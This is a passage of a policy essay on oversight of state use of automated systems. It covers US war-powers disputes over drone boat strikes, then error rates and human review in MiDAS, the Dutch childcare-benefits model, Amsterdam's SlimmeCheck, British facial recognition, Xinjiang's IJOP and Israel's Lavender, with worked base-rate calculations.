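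Barack Obama's administration relied on a similar argument in Libya in 2011. American aircraft, some of them armed drones, were taking part in a NATO bombing campaign when the 60 days ran out in May. The administration told Congress in June that American participation could continue because it involved no sustained fighting, no ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this by citing the combined limits on the mission, the exposure of US forces, the risk of escalation and the means used. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed. The House refused to authorise the operation but refused to cut its funding, and the bombing continued until October.

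Trump reported the first boat strike to Congress on 4 September 2025, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock ran out on 3 November. By then there had been at least 14 strikes, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told selected lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official said in the Daily Herald that people had always understood the law to concern "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". The strikes were carried out mostly by drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

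The administration therefore claims to be in an armed conflict without hostilities, although the drafters in 1973 chose "hostilities" as the broader term. Its lawyers could reply that "armed conflict" comes from international law and "hostilities" from a domestic statute, so their meanings can differ. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why the domestic term should be narrower here.

The boat strikes also stretch the Libyan precedent. Koh relied on several limits, and Libya had an army with air defences. If low risk to American troops is enough to show that strikes are not hostilities, a president needs less consent from Congress when the targets are less able to defend themselves. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, calls the claim that such airstrikes are not hostilities a "dangerous fiction" invented by the people who order them.

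CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the total death toll at at least 248 after a strike on 5 December 2026. CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) had counted 231 deaths in 69 strikes by 20 September. Roughly 180 of the 248 people died after the 60-day limit. These counts depend on the military's announcements, which rarely name the dead.

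Presidents of both parties have also avoided the limit by treating repeated attacks on the same enemy as separate events, each with its own 60 days. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, criticises this practice. Because attacks can be split up this way, an overseer should add up strikes and deaths across the whole campaign.

### Votes in Congress

If the deadline does not apply, opponents have to win votes to stop an operation. A 1983 Supreme Court decision, *INS v. Chadha*, probably means that a resolution has no legal force unless the president has had the chance to veto it. Opponents therefore need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes.

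| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | Senate | End the boat strikes | 48–51, failed |
| 6 November 2025 | Senate | Bar military action in Venezuela | 49–51, failed |
| 17 December 2025 | House | End the boat strikes | 210–216, failed |
| 23 June 2026 | Senate, after the House | End the war with Iran | Passed |
| 23 July 2026 | House | End the war with Iran | 214–208, passed |

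Four senior House Democrats introduced another war powers resolution on 2 September 2026, the anniversary of the first strike. In their announcement, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026), they complained that nobody could tell whether the strikes had reduced the flow of drugs.

Both chambers of Congress passed binding resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed both. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) therefore wrongly described the June vote as the first time both chambers had directed a president to leave hostilities. The June votes did not end the war, since the House was voting on it again a month later.

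The executive's best argument is that drone campaigns fall outside the purpose of the 1973 law because they put almost no Americans at risk. Congress passed the law after presidents had sent hundreds of thousands of Americans to fight in Vietnam without a declaration of war. According to *Congress Tries to Pull War Powers Back From the White House* (2025), the executive also argues that Article II of the Constitution gives the president independent power to order such strikes. It can add that a Democratic president set the precedent in Libya and that Congress has voted on the boat strikes and declined to stop them.

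But the resolution also says that authorisation may not be inferred unless a law specifically grants it, so a failed attempt to stop the strikes does not count as consent. The resolution was also meant to do more than protect troops. Its opening section calls for the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president on entering hostilities, and an attack can start a war even if the people who launch it are safe. Waxman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2025) that he usually gives the military the benefit of the doubt but could not do so here, because of how its leadership had treated legal advice. A legislature could close this gap by defining hostilities to include any lethal military strike, even when its own troops are not at risk.

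### Why democracies like uncrewed weapons

Sauer and Schörnig anticipated much of this a decade earlier in *Killer drones* (2012), which asked why democracies were leading in uncrewed aircraft. Of the 34 countries then listed as owning medium or heavy drones, 24 were democracies. Wealth partly explains this, but even rich countries have to choose what to buy. In 2004, for example, the US Army gave up the Comanche, a fast, stealthy helicopter, in favour of slower, less advanced drones.

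Sauer and Schörnig start from Immanuel Kant's 1795 argument that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will be cautious about starting one. They point out that cautious citizens may still agree to a war if they expect to lose little money and few lives. Drones seem likely to save money and keep soldiers out of danger. Voters are least willing to accept casualties in wars a country could have avoided, so protecting soldiers matters most there. Fighting with drones also seems to fit a democracy's respect for law and individual life. But if the fear of losing money and lives kept democracies peaceful, reducing those losses could make them more willing to fight, and Sauer and Schörnig expect this in the long run.

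The "hostilities" argument makes this problem worse. Sauer and Schörnig worried that voters and legislators would object less to a war that put no soldiers at risk. Under the Justice Department's reading, the president does not even need the legislators' consent.

Their argument is theoretical, and there is little evidence for it. Owning a drone is different from using it to attack, and many autocracies have bought armed drones since 2012. The votes in Congress support the theory only weakly. The House voted to end the Iran war days after four American troops had died (Roll Call, *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House*, 2026), but had earlier refused to end a campaign in which the targets could not shoot back. However, only a few votes separated the two results, the Iran war was far larger, and the Senate had already voted to end it in June, before those deaths. A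 better test would compare how legislatures vote on crewed and uncrewed operations of similar size and cost.

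## Measure how often an automated decision is wrong

Whether a use of software is necessary and proportionate depends partly on how many people it harms by mistake. Agencies usually give this as a single percentage, but a system can be "99.9% accurate" even if most of the people it flags have done nothing. An overseer therefore has to convert the percentage into a number of people.

### From a percentage to a number of people

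Suppose police scan a crowd of 1,000,000 that includes 100 wanted people. The software catches 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wanted people | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| 999,900 other people | About 1,000 (false positives) | About 998,900 (true negatives) |

In a million scans, the software sends police about 1,090 alerts, of which 90, or 8%, are correct. The claim of 99.9% accuracy is also true, because the software makes only about 1,010 mistakes across all the scans.

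The false positive rate, 0.1% here, is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of people who are not wanted. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are right. That share depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the crowd that is wanted. If b is the base rate, s the share of wanted people the software catches and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are right is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

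The share of alerts that are right also depends on the threshold. Face-recognition software scores how closely two faces resemble each other and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the operator sets. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. The table shows the share of alerts that are right at three invented thresholds, again in a crowd of a million.

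| Wanted people in the crowd | Loose: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 90% | 99.9% |

The same software can therefore be nearly useless in one place and reliable in another. How many wrong alerts are acceptable depends on what an alert leads to. A system whose alerts are right 8% of the time may be tolerable if they lead only to a letter asking for a payslip, but it is not tolerable if they lead to an automatic fine.

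Police in Western Australia reported the more flattering of two error rates in November 2026, after a five-month trial of live face recognition. They counted nine incorrect alerts in 1,380,882 scans, a rate of 0.00065%, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). A civil-liberties group disputed the calculation. The system had raised 292 alerts, according to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026), so 3.08% of them were wrong. Both rates are correct, and 3% is still a good result, but it is nearly 5,000 times the rate the police announced.

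### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. The $47 million system was designed to work without human intervention, according to a state report. The agency had reasons to want more fraud findings. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the recession, and auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

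Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, who had claimed benefits after losing his job, that he owed $19,910. He protested through the agency's website, but it seized his tax refund the following June. In September it declared its findings "null and void", according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

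The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The computer had started the other 22,589, and an investigator had then looked at them. The agency reversed 44% of those, so errors were less common when staff were involved but still frequent.

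Many accounts, including Carr's, give the error rate as 93%, a figure from an earlier stage of the review. The Associated Press (2017) reported it that January, when the agency had checked 22,427 cases decided by computer. If those cases are part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

All these percentages are shares of accusations, so they correspond to the share of wrong alerts in the worked example. We cannot calculate the false positive rate from them, because the agency did not report how many honest claimants MiDAS had examined and cleared.

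Error rates also depend on what counts as wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to defraud anyone. By that account, MiDAS often identified a real overpayment but wrongly called it fraud. The distinction is fair, but the penalties were for fraud. The agency also cancelled some findings because an employer would not supply weekly wage records. Those reversals mean that nobody could prove fraud, which is weaker than showing that the claimant was honest.

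The most common cause was the averaging of wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 a week throughout the quarter, including the weeks on benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes to this averaging 72% of the reversals up to then in cases that staff had handled. Robodebt made the same error with yearly income.

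The agency held all the data, but outsiders exposed the problem. Lawyers who challenged the accusations discovered that the state had no evidence for them. There had been earlier signs in the appeals system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, and that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. The auditor published the 8% figure in February 2016, more than two years after MiDAS started. The 93% figure came out eleven months later, after a congressman, Sander Levin, intervened.

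Only 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7%, went through an appeal, so appeals alone could not have corrected the errors. Teddy Broe, another claimant in the court case, said he did not protest at first because he had never received the agency's messages. The agency refunded $20.8 million in all, and in January 2024 a judge approved a further $20 million for about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

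### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and the tax authority can reclaim it if they did not qualify. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that not having it raised the score.

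The authority could lawfully check immigration status, because a parent's right to the allowance depends on legal residence. In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection regulator found that this did not justify using nationality as a sign of risk, and called the practice discriminatory. A model that learns from past inspections can also reproduce the inspectors' habits. If inspectors checked foreign parents more closely, they would have found more mistakes among them, and the model would have rated foreign parents as higher risk.

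The penalties made each wrong suspicion much more harmful. For years the authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000.

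The number of victims is not the model's error rate. Many of the parents came under suspicion because investigators targeted all the customers of a childcare agency, not because of the model. Calculating an error rate would require the score of every application, the outcome of every inspection and a random sample of applications that the model had rated as safe. The ministry could easily rebut an overseer who cited the number of victims as proof that the model was inaccurate.

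The tax authority held the evidence throughout. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began to challenge its decisions in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Parliament did not see her memo until 2020. In the meantime, two journalists, at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament pressed for the files. A regulator did not establish how the model had used nationality until seven years after it was introduced.

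### Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built SlimmeCheck ("smart check"), a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city left nationality, age and sex out of the inputs. Sania and colleagues report that in tests before the pilot, the model still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality, and those with non-Western nationalities, more often than others. Leaving nationality out doesn't prevent this if other inputs, such as a person's past income or address, vary with it.

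The developers gave the cases in the training data different weights until the gap nearly closed, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw reported that the bias then returned in a different direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project in November 2023.

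A correction that works on old cases may therefore fail on new ones, so an overseer should ask for error rates by group from live use. The agency should also state which error rate it has equalised. Suppose 10% of applicants in one group and 5% in another have made a serious mistake, and a model catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications in both groups. The false positive rates are equal, but per 1,000 applicants the first group has 80 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 47% of its flags are right. The second has 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so only 30% are right. To equalise that share too, with the same false positive rates, the model would have to catch a smaller share of the mistakes in the first group, for example 38% against 80% in the second. When groups make mistakes at different rates, no imperfect model can equalise the false positive rate,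 the share of mistakes caught and the share of flags that are right, except in trivial cases such as a model that catches no mistakes. Choosing which of the three to give up is a political decision that a council should make openly.

Here too the city held the data, but it checked the model for errors before relying on it, let outside evaluators take part and published the results. The problem emerged within months. Of the three failures, this one cost the least, because the pilot was small and the city ended it.

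### Live face recognition in Britain

British police first encountered the base-rate problem during the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials of 2016 to 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the ten trials and reported in July 2019 that they could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct. The force put its error rate at one in 1,000 because it divided by the number of faces scanned rather than by the number of matches. Producing the higher error rate took about three years and an outside team with access to the control room.

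The results are now far better. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts for the year. If each arrest followed one correct alert, at most 1.2% of alerts were wrong. About seven in ten stop-and-searches in England and Wales lead to no further action, so on this measure the cameras are wrong less often than officers' suspicions.

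Two trials of about the same size show how much the place matters.

| | Croydon, south London | Railway stations in London |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 to March 2026 | February to July 2026 |
| Operations | 24 | 18 |
| Faces scanned | 470,000 | More than 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests | 173 | 0 |

The Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* and the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The false positive rates in Croydon and on the railway were nearly identical, but more than 99% of the Croydon alerts were right, while the railway system's only alert in six months was wrong. The forces chose their own watchlists and may have used different settings, so the number of wanted people passing by may not explain all of the difference.

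The railway trial cost £320,786, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026). Sampson, a former surveillance-camera commissioner, said that when police are trying to catch people, success "means people being caught". British Transport Police nevertheless announced in August that it would extend the trial to Underground stations.

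#### What a laboratory test can establish

Police records don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows who walked past. To measure that, testers have to send known people past the cameras. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, took footage of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in 2022 and ran it through newer software from the company Corsight. Most of the volunteers were extras, and the rest were police cadets. At a threshold of 55, which some police operations have used, the software recognised 89% of volunteers on the watchlist. The rate may be lower for wanted people, because the testers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones.

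With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 5,700. With 1,800 faces, it wrongly flagged one in 57,000, because each extra face is another chance of a false match. In the crowd of a million with 100 wanted people, the longer list would give 89 correct alerts and about 175 false ones, so 34% of alerts would be correct. Cutting the list to a tenth at random would not improve that share, because it would also remove nine in ten of the wanted people. A shorter list improves the share only if police keep the people who are likely to pass that camera.

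The laboratory judged the software fair between ethnic groups at a threshold of 55, but not at 50 with the longer watchlist. In that second case, the differences in false alerts were statistically significant, and the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests. At 55, only three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman) triggered false alerts, even against a list of 180,000 faces. With so few false alerts, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference between groups.

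#### Eight false alerts out of ten

The Metropolitan Police's figures show that eight of its ten false facial recognition alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

An overseer can check that reply. Black people make up 13.5% of London's population. If they made up the same share of the faces scanned, and false alerts were random, the chance that eight or more out of ten false alerts would involve Black people would be about four in a million. If 40% of the people scanned were Black, the chance would be about 1.2%, and if half were, 5.5%. The force's claim is therefore plausible only if roughly half the people passing the cameras were Black. That may be true of some sites, and the force should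 be able to produce an estimate for each.

A watchlist with many Black faces could also explain part of the imbalance, because software tends to confuse people of the same ethnicity. Innocent Black Londoners would still face the higher risk, whatever the cause.

#### Searches after the event

Police also compare recorded images with their photo archives. The low error rates of live cameras do not apply to these searches, because the pictures are often worse and the suspect may not be in the archive. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that the software for these searches wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

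Earlier tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which became public in December 2025, found that at one setting the national police database's software returned a false match for 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police leaders had raised the threshold for a match in 2024 to reduce this bias, then lowered it after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. A force that reports only its figures for live facial recognition leaves out database searches, which have the worse record.

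### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Better accuracy would have reduced the harm from every system so far, but not from Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Police use it to watch the region's Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. It combines medical files, biometric data, utility bills, phone activity, people's movements and even records of second-hand car sales. Some of the cameras connected to it run software designed to recognise Uyghur faces. Officials can also enter a resident's religious practices, such as donating to a mosque.

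The data collection is sophisticated, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determine whom the police detain. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app for a 2019 study and found that it directed officers to investigate people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, suddenly stopped using a smartphone or stayed abroad too long.

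In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked government bulletin as part of the China Cables. According to the bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. About two-thirds of the people listed had lost their freedom by the time officials wrote the bulletin. China's government called the leaked documents fabricated. Outsiders learned the figures more than two years later, and only because somebody risked leaking them.

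How often such a list is wrong depends on its purpose. If it is meant to predict violence, as the government says, it would fail the base-rate test. Even if 100 of the 24,412 people had been planning an attack, a generous assumption, more than 99% of the flags would have been wrong. But the platform may make very few errors if its purpose is to find people who pray, travel or use a particular app. In that case, correcting its spelling of names or improving its cameras would help the police detain more of the people they were after.

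Moscow's face-payment system raises the same objection on a smaller scale. By 2022, police had detained 141 residents whom the system had identified as protesters, Sania and colleagues report. Even if an auditor found all 141 matches correct, that would not justify the detentions. An overseer should therefore ask whether the law may punish or burden people for the trait in question before asking how well the software detects it.

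### Records to demand

If the purpose is lawful, the following records let an overseer calculate the error rate without relying on the agency's percentage.

| Record | What it should contain | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | People examined, people flagged and errors found, with the threshold and watchlist size | An agency can present a short trial with no errors as proof of safety |
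| Ground truth | Who decided whether each flag was right, on what evidence, and what counted as right | An overpayment can pass for a fraud |
| Error by group | Wrong flags and people examined, by ethnicity, sex, age and nationality, from live use | A bias can stay hidden in a good average |
| Reversals on appeal | Decisions made, appeals lodged, and decisions reversed, month by month | People who never appealed count as correctly accused |
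| Missed cases | Results for known test subjects, or for a random sample of people the system cleared | Nobody can weigh the benefit against the errors |

The ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which decisions are checked, needs the most care because the agency often supplies it. For example, the Israeli army reportedly put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, but the army itself had judged which of the people Lavender marked were militants. With face recognition, checking identity papers can show whether a match was right, but not whether the person belonged on the watchlist.

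If a trial finds no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The Home Office scanned about 7,500 faces at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 and recorded no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The true rate could therefore have been as high as about one in 2,500. That met the trial's target of one in 1,000, but it cannot show that the system would perform as well as the cameras in Croydon.

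When errors are common, a small sample is enough to reveal them. Michigan took nearly four years to publish an 85% error rate for MiDAS's computer-only fraud findings. An auditor with the power to inspect files could have checked 100 of those findings, drawn at random, in the system's first months. If the error rate was already 85%, the auditor would have expected about 85 of them to be wrong, give or take seven.

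## Test whether the human review is real

A person often does make the final decision, as governments usually say when critics find errors in a system, but that person may not catch the errors. When Michigan re-examined fraud findings that both MiDAS and an investigator had handled, it reversed 44% of them. An overseer can check whether reviewers had the time, information and authority to reject the machine's output.

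| What to measure | Record to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Log of when reviewers opened and approved each file | Most approvals take less time than reading the file would |
| Information shown | A copy of the reviewer's screen | It shows a score but not the evidence behind it |
| Rate of rejection | Approvals and rejections by each reviewer | Reviewers reject far fewer cases than the machine gets wrong |
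| Penalty for rejecting | Forms, appraisal rules, disciplinary files | Rejecting needs a written reason or a superior's consent, and approving needs neither |
| Quota | Orders and messages from superiors | Superiors chose the number before anyone knew how many real cases existed |

Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of decisions they reject. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. If the software was wrong 5% of the time, they corrected at most 12% of its errors, even if every change was right. Polish researchers blamed the low rate of changes on a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the software was objective.

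A low rejection rate may also mean that the machine is nearly always right. An overseer can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the real cases and removing them before anyone acts on them. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate is probably between 10% and 34%.

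### How Lavender marked people

The Israeli army's Lavender system gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Abraham (2024) revealed the system in *‘Lavender’*, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They told him it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, dates the list of people marked to the first six weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

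No outsider has inspected Lavender, but Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how it probably works. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. In the method, called positive-unlabelled learning, developers give the software data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger population whose status nobody has checked. The software looks for features the suspects share, then scores everyone else on those features.

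A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, suggests that the features might include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and often changing one's phone or address. Such changes might help to pick out militants in peacetime, but in a war civilians also lose their phones and flee their homes.

Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target, so lowering that score lengthens the list. According to Abraham, the system sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that once belonged to a militant.

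The reported 10% error rate came from a sample of several hundred names that the army checked by hand about two weeks into the war. It is a share of the people marked, so it already reflects the base rate and would mean about 3,700 wrong names. But a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one.

### Twenty seconds for each name

One officer told Abraham he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The armed groups have no women fighters, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind the score, so their check could not catch a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name. If half of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, a perfect check for sex would have let through 1,850 men.

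At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, which one officer could finish in six weeks by working five hours a day. At two hours each, they take 74,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work for one person. To do that in six weeks, the army would have needed about 176 analysts working ten hours a day without a day off. A large intelligence service could probably have found that many, and it could also have marked fewer people, so the army had alternatives to a 20-second check. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own practice, and only the approval logs could show how long his colleagues took.

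In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) writes that the pressure for more targets came from the top. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. That total does not measure Lavender's output, because it includes buildings, for which the army had another system, the Gospel.

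*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure for quantity and tired analysts all contributed to hurried reviews. These causes need different remedies. Training might reduce automation bias, but it would not help an officer whose commander is demanding more names.

### Permitted civilian deaths

After an officer approved a name, the army still had to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war they could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the army had accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, put the limit in the 2014 Gaza war at one civilian for a high-ranking target, according to the NZ Herald.

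*The New York Times* supported the higher figure in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said they remained lawful.

A limit on deaths per target does little to limit total deaths. Fifteen deaths for each of the 37,000 people on the list would be 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population. The army didn't strike everyone on the list, and many strikes killed fewer people than the limit allowed. But a reviewer could have kept to the limit every time without having to consider how many people the campaign was killing in total.

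The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* reasonably objects that an army that estimates civilian deaths may be trying to reduce them. It points out that one of Abraham's own sources said bombing was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The 20-second check was therefore not the only human step. How much the later step protected civilians depends on whether officers weighed each case or only checked that the estimated deaths were under a set limit.

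It also depends on where the number came from. Abraham reported that software estimated how many people were in a house partly from how many had left the neighbourhood, and that nobody checked the house itself. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the data, but an officer could not have learned from a block's average that three displaced families were sheltering in one home.

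### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF) denied most of this in a 2024 statement to *The Guardian*. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

| Point in dispute | Officers' testimony | Military's account | Other evidence |
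|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people and marks targets | Cross-references intelligence, and does not list people approved for attack | The 2023 presentation supports the officers |
| Human review | Sometimes about 20 seconds | Directives require an independent examination | No logs are public |
| Civilian deaths | Fixed limits of 15 or 20 for a junior militant | An individual assessment for each target | The *New York Times* report supports a limit of 20 |
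| Size of the list and error rate | About 37,000 people, 10% wrong | No figures | None |

Both accounts of the review could be true, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers then skip. An overseer who obtained only the directive would not learn whether officers did the examination.

More testimony came out in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), an article by the film's directors, says they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and describes "virtually no acts of refusal". The National (2026) reports that one interviewee had helped to develop Lavender. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, another said the army had used Lavender to compile a list of 60,000 to 70,000 phones supposedly linked to Hamas. That may be consistent with the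 figure of 37,000 people, since a person can own several phones. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers also said the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations and objected that nobody could verify who the anonymous speakers were or whether they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF later denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or letting AI select targets. The soldiers understandably asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, but the objection still has some merit. The film is not independent confirmation of Abraham's 2024 investigation, because he co-directed it and the two may share some sources.

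Nobody outside the army knows what share of its strikes began with Lavender. When AP asked about one airstrike that a source had called a mistake, a spokesperson denied that AI was used during the strike but would not say whether it had helped select the target. It is also unclear whether the army still uses Lavender. Sania and colleagues cite unconfirmed reports that it stopped, partly because of international pressure, while Ara describes the system as still in use. Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud services in September 2025, but it did so over the storage of intercepted phone calls, which doesn't show whether the army still uses Lavender.

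The missing evidence probably exists in the army's systems. An Israeli investigator with the power to demand it could take a random sample of approved names and check when each was approved and what intelligence the officer had opened by then.

### Experiments on automation bias

Soldiers under pressure are hard to study, but researchers have tested in calmer settings how people treat a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and then could change their answers.

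People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short course on AI could therefore make reviewers less careful than no course. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact size of the effects.

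Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found less cause for concern in the Netherlands. Their participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after reading a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. People with automation bias would follow the algorithm more often, but the 605 participants in the first experiment did not. The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result, though participants followed either kind of advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor this effect of stereotypes.

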